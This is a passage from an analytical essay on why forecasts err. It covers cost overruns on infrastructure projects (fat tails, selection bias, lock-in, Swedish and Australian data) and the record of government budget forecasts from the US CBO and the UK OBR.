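| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

IT projects and hydroelectric dams have almost the same average cost overrun, but IT projects are only half as likely to go more than 50% over budget. The IT overruns above 50% must therefore be much larger, on average, than those for dams. If all the other projects had finished exactly on budget, these large overruns would average about 400% for IT and 200% for dams. Most IT projects finish reasonably close to their budgets, but a minority cost several times as much as planned.

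A distribution has a *fat tail* if very extreme outcomes remain fairly likely. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that a Pareto distribution, a type of power law, fitted the overruns best. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) had already reported a power law for IT projects in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*. Among projects that cost more than some level t, the share that cost more than a higher level x is

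(t/x)^α

where α describes the tail, and a smaller α means a fatter one. (It has nothing to do with the α that measured forecasters' preferences.) If α is 1.5, about 35% of the projects that exceed any given level in the tail also exceed twice that level, and 35% of those exceed four times it. The lognormal distribution behaves very differently. In the earlier example with a median of 100, about 4% of projects cost more than 200, but only one in 160 of those costs more than 400.

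The average cost of the projects above t is t plus the area under this curve beyond t. That area is t/(α − 1), so the average is

t + t/(α − 1) = αt/(α − 1)

If α is 1 or less, the area is infinite and the distribution has no finite average. If α is between 1 and 2, the average exists but the variance is infinite, so a standard deviation calculated from past projects tends to keep growing as more projects finish.

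Suppose that a fifth of an agency's projects cost more than 1.5 times their estimates, and that costs above that level follow a Pareto distribution. In multiples of the estimate:

| | α = 2.5 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| P80 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| P95 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| P99 | 5.0 | 11.1 |
| Average cost of projects above P80 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

An agency that reports only "at most 1.5 times the estimate, with 80% probability" would report the same figure in both cases, although its exposure to costs above that figure is far greater in the second. A bound set at a higher probability would show the difference, but it depends heavily on α, which the agency has to estimate from its few most extreme projects. Only 13 nuclear waste storage projects in the dataset exceeded their estimates by more than 50%.

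When overruns have fat tails, a single project can also change the average substantially. Budzier and Flyvbjerg found an average cost overrun of 195% across ten Summer Olympics and a median of 121%. Excluding Montreal 1976, which overran by 720%, lowers the average to 137% but the median only to 115%.

For reasons like this, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui recommended using the median. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that the median suits someone who accepts an even chance of an overrun, but that a portfolio manager needs the mean. They are right about portfolios, so an owner who follows Linesight's advice to budget each of many projects at P50, the median, will run short of money if costs have a long upper tail.

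Flyvbjerg and colleagues go further and describe most types of project as having "infinite" risk. The risk is infinite only in the fitted curve, since governments eventually cancel real projects or run out of money. In practice, this means the worst overrun so far is a poor guide to the worst one possible.

### How common and how large underruns are

In the 2026 figures, 49% of projects were on or under budget. IT projects do not account for all of the difference from 2002. About 979 IT projects went more than 50% over budget, so at most 4,617 of the 5,651 other projects (82%) can have overrun. The true share is probably well below that, because the 82% assumes that no IT project overran by 50% or less.

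| Projects | Baseline | Share that overran | Average overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 Australian transport projects | contract award | 95% | 12% |
| 258 transport projects in 20 countries | decision to build | 86% | 28% |
| 51 larger Australian transport projects | first announcement | 65% | 52% |
| 11,011 projects of 23 types | final investment decision | 51% | 51% |
| 542 Australian transport projects | first announcement | 34% | 24% |

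The 58 projects at the top of the table come from earlier work by Love, which Flyvbjerg and colleagues used against him in their reply. Almost all of those projects overran, but their average overrun is the smallest listed, so the share of projects that overrun is evidently a poor guide to how much money a government needs. The average for the 11,011 projects weights each type by its number of projects, and would be 31% if IT projects were excluded.

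Underruns are usually much smaller than overruns. Among the 51 Australian projects, the largest underrun was 34% and the largest overrun was 520%. Some of this asymmetry is unavoidable, because an underrun can't exceed 100%. But it remains when costs are compared as ratios. The project with the largest overrun cost 6.2 times its estimate, while the one with the largest underrun cost its estimate divided by 1.5.

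The imbalance is just as large in money. Terrill and colleagues extended the Australian data to early 2020 and found A$38 billion of overruns and A$4 billion of underruns. The 14% of projects that went more than 50% over caused over 80% of the overruns by value. By the method of Elliott and colleagues, these estimates would be rational only if governments considered overestimating about nine times as bad as underestimating.

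Some types of project show little bias. Solar farms overran by 1% on average, and only one of the 41 went more than 50% over. Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute this to modular construction, because a solar farm repeats the same panel thousands of times, whereas most nuclear plants and dams are one-offs. The explanation is reasonable, but 41 projects are too few to estimate reliably how often large overruns occur.

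Average overruns are also low in some countries. Terrill and colleagues cite studies that found averages of 5.5% for Swedish roads, 5% for Canadian roads and 14% for Canadian railways. A Dutch study that used the same method as the 2002 article found 16.5%. A planner in one of these countries who applied the international averages would overestimate the cost of most projects.

At the other extreme, all 23 Olympic Games for which Budzier and Flyvbjerg have data overran, by 159% on average. For other types of project, between 10% and 60% of projects typically come in on or under budget. Even so, the Olympic record does not justify leaving the lower end off a forecast. If every host had doubled its bid budget, ten of the 23 Games would have cost less than the doubled amount. Beijing 2008 and Pyeongchang 2018 had the smallest overruns, at 2% each, so a host that doubled its budget could plausibly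 have had almost half of the doubled amount left over.

### Optimism or misrepresentation?

In "Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects: Error or Lie?" (2002), Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded that the underestimation was mostly lying. They reached this by elimination. If imperfect methods and bad luck were to blame, overestimates should be about as common as underestimates, and errors should shrink as methods improve. They found neither pattern. Honest optimism could explain errors in one direction, but they did not believe that a whole profession could stay optimistic for 70 years without learning from its mistakes. The remaining explanation was *strategic misrepresentation*, in which planners deliberately give low estimates to help their projects win approval.

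Flyvbjerg and colleagues also had some direct evidence. In the 1980s, the planning scholar Martin Wachs interviewed people who had worked on forecasts for American public transport. Planners, engineers and economists told him they had had to "cook" the numbers to satisfy their superiors. One planner had repeatedly lowered cost figures and raised passenger figures for a local politician who wanted a federal grant. Wachs acknowledged that most of this evidence was circumstantial, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues did not claim final proof.

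The argument by elimination is weaker evidence of lying than the interviews are. A one-sided record rules out errors centered on zero, but it doesn't show anyone's motives. An estimating method that always leaves out the cost of later design changes would produce the same record even if nobody lied. Professions also do not always learn from experience, especially when a project takes so long that the people who estimated its cost have changed jobs before it opens.

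Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui called the choice between error and lie a false dichotomy, and emphasized changes in a project's scope and the complexity of large projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that these factors are real but are not the root cause, because planners know that projects tend to grow and still allow too little for it. In 2002 they had rejected optimism as a primary cause, but by 2018 they treated optimism and deception as complementary and relied heavily on psychological research into overconfidence.

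Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui then disputed the psychological explanation too. In *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era* (2019), they argued that the data behind the *planning fallacy*, the tendency to plan as if things will go well, rested on methodological artifacts.

Using independent data from Australia, Terrill and colleagues report that substantive changes in scope explained only 11% of overruns, which is evidence against the view that projects overrun mainly because governments decide to build more. They also found that overruns were 23% higher on average for projects that received their funding commitment during an election campaign. This fits the political explanation, although campaign promises may also be made more hastily than others.

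The same ambiguity affects projects that politicians announce before formally committing to them. Terrill and colleagues found that these projects overran by 35% on average, compared with 13% for other projects. After governments had committed to them, their costs rose by 16%, only slightly more than the costs of other projects did. Most of the extra overrun therefore came from the early estimate, which could have been too low because a politician wanted it low or because nobody had designed the project yet.

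Optimism and misrepresentation would both make planners' estimates too low. But governments also choose projects partly by estimated cost, so a project whose cost is underestimated by chance is more likely to be chosen. The projects that get built could therefore overrun on average even if the estimates for all proposed projects were unbiased.

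## How overruns can arise from unbiased estimates

Suppose that two proposed bridges would each cost 100, and that the planners' estimate for each is equally likely to be 80 or 120. The estimates are right on average. The government can afford only one bridge, so it builds the one that looks cheaper. One time in four both estimates are 120, and the bridge comes in 16.7% under its estimate. The other three times, the government builds a bridge with an estimate of 80, which overruns by 25%. The average overrun is

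0.75 × 25% − 0.25 × 16.7% ≈ 15%

although neither estimate was biased. About four points of the 15 would appear even if the government tossed a coin, because an error of 20 is a larger percentage of 80 than of 120. Selection causes the rest. In money, the errors average zero over all the estimates and 10 over the bridges that the government builds.

Statisticians call this *selection bias*. Auction economists call a similar effect the *winner's curse*. When several bidders estimate the value of the same item, the highest bidder has probably overestimated it.

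The size of the bias depends on how many candidates there are and how much they differ. A government that picks the cheapest-looking of three bridges that each cost 100 will face an overrun seven times in eight, about as often as in the 2002 study of transport projects. But if the only alternative to the first bridge would cost 200 and is estimated at 160 or 240, the government always builds the first bridge and overruns only half the time. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for a choice among three options, each estimated with a typical error of 1. On average, the chosen option fell short of its estimate by 0.85 when the options were equally good, by 0.54 when their true values were 1 apart, and by 0.07 when they were 3 apart.

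Choosing projects by their estimated cost also makes sound intervals look wrong. Suppose planners attach a sound 80% interval to every estimate, so that one candidate in ten will cost more than the upper end and one in ten will cost less than the lower end. If the government picks the project with the lowest estimate from five that would actually cost the same, its cost will exceed the upper end 41% of the time and fall below the lower end about once in 100,000. An auditor who saw only the finished projects might conclude that the lower ends were useless, although they were right for the full list of candidates.

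### A model of selection

Economists had applied this idea to construction costs by the 1980s. Quirk and Terasawa (1986), in *Sample selection and cost underestimation bias in pioneer projects*, noted that private companies building first-of-a-kind plants had overruns almost as large as those in defense. They showed that unbiased estimates could lead to such overruns because companies abandon projects that look expensive. They also showed that the resulting bias among the projects that are built can grow with a project's uncertainty.

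Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, gave a more general model:

- X is a project's true payoff, such as its ratio of benefits to costs. Nobody learns it unless the government builds the project.
- Y is the forecast payoff, Y = f(X, ε), where ε is a random error independent of X, and a higher ε gives a higher forecast.
- Forecasts are right on average over all candidates: E(Y − X) = 0.
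- The government builds the project if Z = g(Y − c, δ) ≥ 0. Here c is the payoff it requires, δ is everything else that sways the decision, such as politics, and g rises with Y − c.

Y − X is the amount by which the forecast overstates the payoff. Underestimating a project's cost makes Y too high, so a positive Y − X goes with an overrun. Eliasson and Fosgerau state four propositions:

1. The payoffs of selected projects are overestimated on average: E(Y − X | Z ≥ 0) > 0.
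2. A higher required payoff c makes this bias larger.
3. If Y = X + ε, the bias is smaller for projects with higher true payoffs. Analysts can check this using completed projects alone.
4. If better projects also tend to get better forecasts, selected projects have higher true payoffs on average than all candidates do, and the gain grows with c.

The first two follow because a project with a given true payoff passes only if its error ε is above some cutoff. Errors above a cutoff are higher on average than errors in general. A stricter test raises the cutoff, since a mediocre project then needs a larger error in its favor to pass.

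Both propositions are slightly too general. The first requires forecasts to be right on average at every level of true payoff, not just over the whole list. Suppose half of the candidate projects are worth 0 and half are worth 10, but cautious planners forecast about 3 for the former and about 7 for the latter. The forecasts are right on average over the whole list, yet a government that builds the projects with forecasts near 7 will get projects worth 10.

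The second can fail when a few candidates are far better than the rest. Suppose 90 candidates are worth 0 and ten are worth 10, and errors of +1 and −1 are equally likely. A required payoff of 0.5 admits the ten good projects and about 45 worthless ones, all overestimated, so the average overestimate is about 0.8. A required payoff of 5 admits only the good ones, whose errors cancel out. Eliasson and Fosgerau miss this case because their proof doesn't account for how a higher required payoff changes the mix of projects that pass. When payoffs on a shortlist vary gradually, stricter selection normally increases the bias.

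### How large the effect could be

To estimate plausible sizes for these overruns, Eliasson and Fosgerau used 461 road and rail investments that had competed for a place in Sweden's transport plan for 2010–2021. They treated the planners' figures as the true benefits B and costs C, and multiplied them by random errors to get the estimates B′ and C′. The benefit errors were normal with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. The cost errors were lognormal with log standard deviation σ, centered so that the percentage overrun, C/C′ − 1, averaged zero over all candidates. This centering removes the four-point effect in the bridge example. They selected the 100 projects with the highest estimated benefit-cost ratio, B′/C′, and compared their estimated costs with their true ones.

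With σ = 0.3, the selected projects cost about 15% more than estimated on average, and with σ = 0.5 about 30% more. When Eliasson and Fosgerau copied the list ten times and selected only a tenth of the candidates, with σ = 0.4, the average overrun was almost 40%. Making the candidates more alike also increased the bias. Average overruns in 21 earlier studies ranged from 0% to 50%, so selection alone could produce overruns of typical size.

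The simulated government ranks every candidate strictly by its benefit-cost ratio, which real governments don't do. Eliasson and Fosgerau cite conflicting studies on whether these ratios influence decisions at all. They argue, however, that estimated costs nearly always matter, because money is scarce, and that planners drop many ideas before anyone publishes an estimate.

Selection is a poor explanation for the most extreme overruns. The worst of the 51 larger Australian projects cost 6.2 times its estimate. With σ = 0.5, only about one candidate in 20,000 would have an estimate that low relative to its true cost. Such projects must have some much larger source of error.

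The model undermines the argument that honest errors would be centered on zero, which had been central to the charge of misrepresentation. It does not show that planners are honest, and Eliasson and Fosgerau say they can refute Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion. In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021), Flyvbjerg and Bester later accepted that selection could bias the record even if every estimate was "honest and balanced". They still concluded that the estimates were biased, citing p-values below 0.0001 from 2,062 projects. But adding more completed projects lowers the p-values without removing selection bias.

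Flyvbjerg and Bester also call cost-benefit analysis, as governments now practice it, worse than worthless. In the Swedish simulation, however, projects chosen by noisy benefit-cost ratios had much higher true ratios than projects chosen at random, so a ranking can be useful even when the figures behind it are too favorable.

Separating selection from ordinary bias requires data on the rejected options. *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?* (Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, 2022) uses such data for 5,610 Californian highway contracts, which attracted 32,619 bids. The state chose the lowest bid 86% of the time. The winning bids totaled $24.88 billion and the final payments $27.65 billion, an overrun of $2.77 billion.

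Because 131 contracts received only one bid, choosing among bids could not have caused their overruns. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö used these contracts to estimate how far bids were too low in general, then estimated how much choosing among several bids had added to overruns. They attributed 24% of the total overrun to systematic bias (95% confidence interval 0 to 45%) and 67% to selection (49 to 82%), leaving 9% unexplained. In simulated data where the true share of systematic bias was 44%, a standard analysis of only the selected options gave an estimate of 100%.

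This is the best direct evidence that selection matters, but it concerns contractors' bids rather than planners' forecasts. It also assumes that lone bids are as biased as competing ones. A contractor who expects rivals has more reason to bid low and recover the money through later contract changes, so the 24% may be too low.

### Reporting the most likely cost

If planners reported the most likely cost of each project and costs were skewed upward, most projects would overrun even if the government built every one proposed. In the earlier lognormal example, where the log standard deviation s is 0.4, about 66% of projects cost more than the most likely figure of 85. On a logarithmic scale, the most likely cost lies s standard deviations below the median, so the share of projects that overrun rises with s.

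The mean of a lognormal distribution is exp(1.5s²) times its most likely value, which gives an average overrun of 27%. The 2002 study found a similar average, 28%, but 86% of its projects overran, compared with 66% under this distribution. Raising s to 1.08 would produce overruns 86% of the time, but the average overrun would then be 475%. If costs are lognormal, reporting the most likely cost can't by itself explain both the average overrun and the share of projects that overran.

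### Swedish projects from first plan to final cost

In *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, Eliasson (2024) tracked 292 Swedish transport investments that first entered the national investment plan in 2010 or later, and separately compared estimates with final costs for all 276 projects finished between 2004 and 2022. The plan covers twelve years and is revised every four. A project normally enters it in early planning, moves to late planning, and then becomes ready to start, with a separate government decision at each step.

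| From | To | Mean change | Median change | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First national plan | Ready to start | almost +60% | about +20% | not given |
| Last national plan before go-ahead | Final cost | +11% | +4% | 36% |
| Go-ahead decision | Final cost | +4% | +1% | 22% |

About 70% of estimates rose between the first plan and the ready-to-start stage. But half of the estimates rose by 20% or less, three quarters rose by less than 50%, and the most common change was close to zero. A minority of projects with very large increases accounted for most of the average. These figures are adjusted with a construction price index that grew faster than general inflation, so the increases in real terms were larger.

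Eliasson infers that early estimates reflect the most likely cost rather than the mean or median. The figures fit that explanation fairly well. If cost changes were lognormal, with the most common change at zero and a median of +20%, about 67% of estimates should rise, close to what Eliasson found. But the mean rise should be only about 31%, so the actual tail is fatter than a lognormal one. A peak at zero could also arise if planners carried some early figures forward without re-estimating them, so it is not firm evidence of what they meant to report.

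Estimates at the go-ahead decision were much better. The median overrun of 1% suggests that overruns and underruns were about equally common. The mean overrun of 4% is small but probably not due to chance, since its standard error is about 1.3 percentage points if the projects' errors were independent. Eliasson also works for the Swedish Transport Administration, which plans these projects, but another government agency, Transport Analysis, has since found the same general pattern. Its *Review of the Swedish Transport Administration's Cost-Control Efforts* (2025) reports that costs rise more often than they fall and that the largest increases generally come in early planning.

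The small average overrun after the go-ahead also suggests that the government rejects few projects at that point. In Eliasson and Fosgerau's simulation, the bias was roughly proportional to the spread of the errors. A spread of 22% would therefore have produced an average overrun of about 11% if the government had chosen projects as strictly as the simulation assumed.

### When the government really decides

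Swedish governments can drop projects at each revision of the plan, but they usually drop fewer than a handful, and often none, so in effect they choose projects using the first estimates, which are the least reliable. Committing to a project before the formal decision to build it is called *lock-in*. The commitment can continue even when the project turns out to be a poor choice.

In the bridge example, suppose the planners choose a bridge estimated to cost 80, then survey the ground and correctly raise the estimate to 100. The government formally approves the bridge at 100 and builds it for that amount. An auditor would find a 25% overrun if they compared the final cost with the estimate used to choose the bridge, but no overrun if they compared it with the estimate at formal approval.

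Cantarelli, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2010), in *Lock-in and Its Influence on the Project Performance of Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects*, found that cost overruns on two Dutch railways were much larger when measured from the government's effective commitment than from formal approval. Parliament approved both projects in 1996, but the researchers judged that the government could no longer withdraw after 1992, when the statutory planning procedure began. The Betuweroute, a freight line from Rotterdam toward Germany, overran by 12.7% measured from 1996 and by 64.6% measured from 1992. For HSL-South, the Dutch part of a high-speed line to Brussels and Paris, the figures were 110% and 404%.

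Two cases cannot show how common lock-in is, and dating the real decision takes judgment. But the evidence of lock-in is fairly strong for the Betuweroute. The government had signed an agreement with Germany about the connection, and it never fully considered expanding inland waterway transport instead. It also did not change its plans when new research suggested that existing routes had more capacity than expected, which would have allowed it to build the line in phases.

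Besides changing the baseline, lock-in can make projects more expensive. Eliasson describes municipalities and landowners who can demand costly additions because they know the government won't cancel the project. Project managers have little reason to look for savings as long as they stay within the estimate. Local promoters gain more from a low early figure if nobody will reconsider the project when the figure rises. Eliasson doubts that the Transport Administration has much reason to mislead, since its funding depends on the total national grant rather than on estimates for individual projects. None of these pressures is a statistical artifact, so the Swedish increases probably combine selection, skew and real growth in costs, though Eliasson's data don't show how much each contributes.

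### What range to give at each stage

Selection calls for moving the range upward, and the corrected range may still extend below the original estimate. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö describe the standard correction, which pulls each estimate toward the average for comparable candidates:

corrected cost = w × estimate + (1 − w) × average

where w = V/(V + U), V is the variance of true costs among the candidates and U is the variance of the estimation errors. If true costs average 100 and both standard deviations are 20, w is one half, and a project with an estimate of 80 has an expected cost of 90. With normal distributions, its 80% interval runs from 72 to 108. There is still a 24% chance that the project will cost less than 80. If the government chooses by the corrected figures, and V and U are right, the projects it builds will not overrun on average. The difficulty is measuring V and U, since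 nobody learns the final cost of a project that the government rejects.

If a project enters the Swedish plan with an estimate of 100, the record suggests that its estimate when it is ready to start will have a median of about 120 and a one-sided 75% interval of "at most 150". About 30% of estimates did not rise at all, but the mean rise was almost 60%, so the quarter of projects that went above 150 must have reached at least 2.5 times their first estimates on average.

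At the go-ahead decision, the same planning system supports a much narrower two-sided range, centered just above the estimate. Reporting only the upper side would omit nearly half of the outcomes. It would also come too late for a government that had committed itself years earlier and needed the wide, skewed range from the first plan.

These ranges may not stay valid if the government changes how it chooses projects. Transport Analysis reports that the Swedish government has become more willing to re-evaluate projects whose costs have risen. If it starts to cancel many of them, the remaining projects will show smaller increases from their first estimates than past projects did. But the government will be choosing partly on late estimates, which still have errors of around 20%. Average overruns after the go-ahead could therefore rise above 4% even if planners estimate as well as before.

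## Which way government budget forecasts err

A government can abandon a bridge that looks too expensive, so even unbiased cost estimates can look too low when only the projects that get built are counted. This selection doesn't distort the record of budget forecasts, because every fiscal year ends with a deficit or surplus to compare with the forecast.

A deficit is hard to forecast because it is the difference between two much larger amounts, spending and revenue. Suppose a government expects to spend 100 and collect 90, leaving a deficit of 10. If it spends 2% more than expected, the deficit grows by 20%. But if spending and revenue both turn out 5% higher, perhaps because prices have risen, the deficit grows by only 5%. The error in a deficit forecast therefore depends on whether the errors in spending and revenue cancel out or add up.

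Official forecasters also usually assume that current policy will continue, even when few people expect it to, so that legislators can measure the cost of a new bill against a fixed starting point.

Forecasters estimate each year's deficit many times. The same agency may be too pessimistic about next year's deficit and too optimistic about the deficit five years after that.

### The American record

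The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a nonpartisan agency that prepares estimates for Congress, compares its projections with actual results every year. Its June 2024 projections for fiscal year 2025, adjusted for the estimated effects of laws Congress passed later, were $4.9 trillion in revenue and $6.9 trillion in outlays. CBO (2026) reports that the revenue projection was 6% too low and the outlay projection was 2% too low. The government collected $334 billion more than projected and spent $121 billion more, so the deficit was $214 billion smaller than projected, a difference equal to 0.7% of gross domestic product (GDP).

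More than half of that error came from tariffs. CBO had assumed that existing tariffs would stay in place, but the administration began raising them in February 2025. Customs duties brought in $195 billion instead of the projected $76 billion. The tariffs changed the direction of the error in CBO's January 2025 update, which was made just before the increases.

| Projection of the 2025 deficit | Actual minus projected | Same, without customs duties |
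|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | −$214 billion | −$95 billion |
| January 2025 | −$101 billion | +$13 billion |

When CBO calculates its forecast errors, it removes the estimated effects of new laws but not the effects of tariff changes the administration makes on its own authority, because such effects can be hard to separate from others. If Congress had passed the same tariff increases, the error would have been much smaller.

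The 2025 error was not unusually large. Between 1985 and 2024, CBO's deficit projections for the *budget year*, which usually begins several months after the projection, had an average absolute error of 1.1% of GDP. The average absolute error was about 6% for revenue and 3% for outlays.

CBO overestimated the deficit roughly two-thirds of the time. If that means 27 years out of 40, a sign test gives a p-value of 0.04, but with 26 years it would be 0.08, so the evidence of bias is borderline. Across all years, CBO overestimated the deficit by an average of only 0.2% of GDP, because its underestimates were larger. Together, these figures imply that its overestimates averaged about 1% of GDP and its underestimates about 1.4%. A forecaster who omitted the upper end of the range because deficits usually come in below the projection would therefore leave out the larger misses.

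Recessions explain part of this pattern. In a 2019 evaluation, CBO found much larger budget-year errors in projections made near the start of a downturn, mostly because it had overestimated revenue. According to its *Accuracy of Projections* page, CBO has overestimated revenue by an average of 1.2% for the budget year and 5.6% for the sixth year of the projection. Yet in its 2026 review, CBO found that budget-year overestimates of revenue were about as common as underestimates. A few very bad years can raise the average error without much changing the number of overestimates. In 2009, for example, CBO overestimated corporate income taxes by 119%.

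The 2019 evaluation also shows how the errors grow with distance. These are the figures for deficits and for federal debt held by the public, as percentages of GDP:

| | Average error (actual minus projected) | Average absolute error | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficit, budget year | −0.2 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Deficit, sixth year | +0.1 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Debt, budget year | −0.3 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
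| Debt, sixth year | +0.6 | 7.1 | 8.8 |

The root mean square error gives extra weight to large misses. The average errors are much smaller than the typical errors. With 34 budget years and a typical error of 1.3, the average has a standard error of about 0.2 even if the years were independent, so an average of −0.2 could easily be chance. Debt errors are larger because they accumulate several years of deficit errors.

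Averages this small can also change sign as new years of data come in. As of 2019, CBO had underestimated sixth-year debt on average, but CBO (2024) reported that its longer-term debt projections had tended to be too high.

Recent deficit projections have erred in both directions. The deficit was smaller than projected in 2022, much larger than projected in 2023 (CBO 2023), and again larger than projected in 2024 (CBO 2025).

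| Fiscal year | Projection made | Actual minus projected deficit (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | July 2021 | −0.8 |
| 2023 | May 2022 | +3.9 |
| 2024 | May 2023 | +1.1 |
| 2025 | June 2024 | −0.7 |

These errors average +0.9, the opposite direction from the long-run record. Lowering each projection by 0.2% of GDP to correct for past bias would have made the average error slightly larger.

CBO has used two-sided ranges. National Taxpayers Union's *CBO's Report on Errors in Its Projections* (2019) quotes the agency's estimate that future deficits had a two-thirds chance of differing from the projection by no more than 1.1% of GDP for the budget year and 1.9% for the sixth year. Of the four errors above, two fall inside the budget-year range, one lies on its edge and one is far outside. Four years are too few to judge the range's coverage, but if CBO had published only one end of it, the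 error would have been on the side without a bound in half of those years.

### When legislators change the law

CBO's record looks very different when its errors include the effects of laws passed after each projection. *The debt is headed to record levels. That's the good news*, by the American political group No Labels, compared the agency's projections from 2000 to 2025 with the results. It found that CBO underestimated the deficit 92% of the time, and every time for projections more than five years ahead. In 2002, CBO projected a surplus of nearly 4% of GDP for 2012, but the government ran a deficit of 6.7%.

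The 92% is weaker evidence than it seems because CBO projects up to ten years ahead, so a single bad year can count as an error in ten projections. The misses include the effects of recessions as well as new laws, and No Labels notes that the worst ones date from the early 2000s, when the government was running surpluses.

Still, new laws probably account for most of the one-sidedness. CBO's sixth-year deficit projections were almost right on average once the effects of new laws were removed. On the same basis, CBO found that its sixth-year projections since 2000 had been more accurate than those of the previous two decades, even though the years since 2000 look bad in the No Labels count.

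The relevant record depends on the reader. The adjusted errors are better for judging CBO's work. An investor who lends to the government for ten years will be repaid out of the actual budget, so they need to allow for laws that Congress hasn't passed yet.

No Labels makes such an allowance by assuming that past errors will repeat. CBO projects that the federal debt will reach 120% of GDP in 2036, and the adjustment raises this to 161%. An upward adjustment is plausible, but one this large is doubtful. In the early 2000s, CBO was projecting that the government would pay off most of its debt, so tax cuts, wars and a financial crisis could produce an enormous error. Today's projection already includes large deficits in every year, so Congress would have to add a great deal more borrowing to produce an error as large.

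### Britain's £65 billion miss

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), an independent body created in 2010, produces the UK government's official forecasts. In March 2024, it forecast that the government would borrow £87 billion in the coming financial year, 2024–25. The government borrowed £152 billion. Receipts were almost exactly as forecast, so nearly all of the £65 billion error came from spending.

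The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) divides the errors on receipts and on spending into four categories: later policy decisions, economic conditions, changes in how statisticians classify items, and a remainder that the OBR calls forecasting differences. Subtracting the receipts errors from the spending errors gives the split for borrowing, in billions of pounds:

| Reason for extra borrowing in 2024–25 | March 2023 forecast | March 2024 forecast |
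|---|---|---|
| Policy changes | +53 | +25 |
| Economic conditions | −28 | −2 |
| Reclassification | +2 | +2 |
| Forecasting differences | +39 | +40 |
| Total | +66 | +65 |

The March 2023 and March 2024 forecasts missed by almost the same amount, but for different reasons. Later policy changes account for most of the error in the March 2023 forecast. The government twice cut the main rate of National Insurance, a tax on earnings, at an estimated cost of £19 billion in 2024–25, and then raised departmental spending by about £33 billion. By March 2024, the forecasters knew about the tax cuts but not about the decisions that would add £22 billion to departments' day-to-day budgets.

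About £40 billion of the later error had nothing to do with new policy or the economy. Half of it came from spending, where the OBR had underestimated grants by central government and had expected departments to leave more of their investment budgets unspent than they did. The other half came from receipts, where corporation tax and income tax from the self-employed brought in less than expected given the state of the economy. Stronger growth in earnings and prices made up for this shortfall, so the forecast for total receipts was accurate.

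Policy and economic surprises are also harder to separate than the table suggests. Inflation was much higher than the OBR had forecast in March 2023. This raised tax receipts by more than welfare and interest payments, which is why the economic surprises appear to have reduced borrowing. But inflation also eroded the real value of departments' budgets, and ministers later increased them. Those increases count as policy changes, although they were partly a delayed effect of inflation. A forecaster in March 2023 who knew what inflation would be but assumed unchanged policy would have predicted even less borrowing than the OBR did, and missed by more.

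Some policy changes are easy to predict. The OBR has to base its forecasts on the government's stated policy, and recent governments have repeatedly frozen fuel duty after forecasts assumed it would rise. A reader can correct for this pattern without knowing anything about the economy. The 2024 freeze alone cost an estimated £3.1 billion.

### How two misses of about £200 billion nearly cancelled

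The forecast with the largest errors in the 2026 report was fairly close on borrowing. In July 2020, early in the pandemic, the OBR published three scenarios for the next five years. In the central one, the government would borrow £116 billion in 2024–25. It actually borrowed £152 billion, £36 billion more.

Spending was £216 billion higher than in the scenario and receipts were £180 billion higher, each about a fifth above the projected amount. But borrowing was 5.2% of GDP, close to the scenario's figure of about 5%.

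Both errors came largely from inflation. Consumer prices rose by 24% over the five years, while the OBR had assumed 8%. Higher prices increased interest payments and welfare benefits, but they also increased wages and therefore income tax receipts. Ministers also added to spending by raising departmental budgets, and to revenue by freezing the thresholds above which people pay higher rates of tax.

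The OBR varied the speed of the economic recovery across its three scenarios but used the same inflation path in all of them. Actual GDP stayed within the scenarios' range, while inflation was far from the assumed path. The scenarios were useful for forecasting borrowing mainly because an inflation error affects both revenue and spending.

A forecaster building a range for government borrowing has to consider what might cause errors in receipts and spending, since past errors on each taken separately aren't enough. Inflation raises both, so if it is the main risk, combining a high figure for spending with a low figure for receipts would give a range that is too wide. A recession, by contrast, lowers receipts and raises spending on benefits, so both errors increase borrowing.

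The direction of an error can depend on the unit. By the end of 2024–25, government debt was £173 billion higher than in the July 2020 scenario, but nearly 9 percentage points lower as a share of GDP, because inflation had made the economy larger in cash terms. Similarly, the March 2024 forecast was £65 billion too low for borrowing but 5.5 percentage points too high for the debt ratio. The ratio was lower than forecast because statisticians had since revised their estimates of past GDP upward and banks had repaid loans from the Bank of England early.

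### Britain's longer record

In *Working paper No.19* (2023), the OBR reviewed all 27 forecasts from its first 13 years. The OBR has tended to overestimate economic growth and underestimate borrowing, according to its *Forecast evaluation report* (2023).

A later update qualifies this. In a passage quoted by the financial news service MNI, the OBR describes its economic and fiscal forecasts since 2010 as somewhat pessimistic in the near term and optimistic in the medium term. It underestimated growth one year ahead by 0.4 percentage points on average and overestimated it at longer horizons. Other UK forecasters showed the same pattern, so political pressure on the OBR is unlikely to explain it. More likely, all the forecasters expected productivity to recover after the financial crisis, and it repeatedly failed to.

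The near-term pattern would have been little help in 2024, when a reader relying on it would have expected the government to borrow slightly less than £87 billion.

Whether the OBR has forecast better than the Treasury, which made the official forecasts before 2010, depends on whether the pandemic is counted. In an answer to a parliamentary question, published on Parallel Parliament, the government described the OBR's forecasts of GDP and borrowing as typically more accurate. But the OBR acknowledges in its working paper that the pandemic had made its average errors larger than the Treasury's at every horizon. Leaving the pandemic out is reasonable when judging forecasters, because nobody could have forecast it in 2019, but not when setting a range, because future budgets will also face shocks.

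The Institute for Fiscal Studies, a research institute in London, reports in *Chancellors' responses to economic news* that UK government borrowing has exceeded the median forecast on three-quarters of occasions since 1982–83. Optimistic forecasts were especially common in the early 1990s, the 2000s and the 2010s, so the forty or so annual results may reflect only a handful of independent misjudgments. The tendency nevertheless continued after the move from Treasury forecasts to independent ones.

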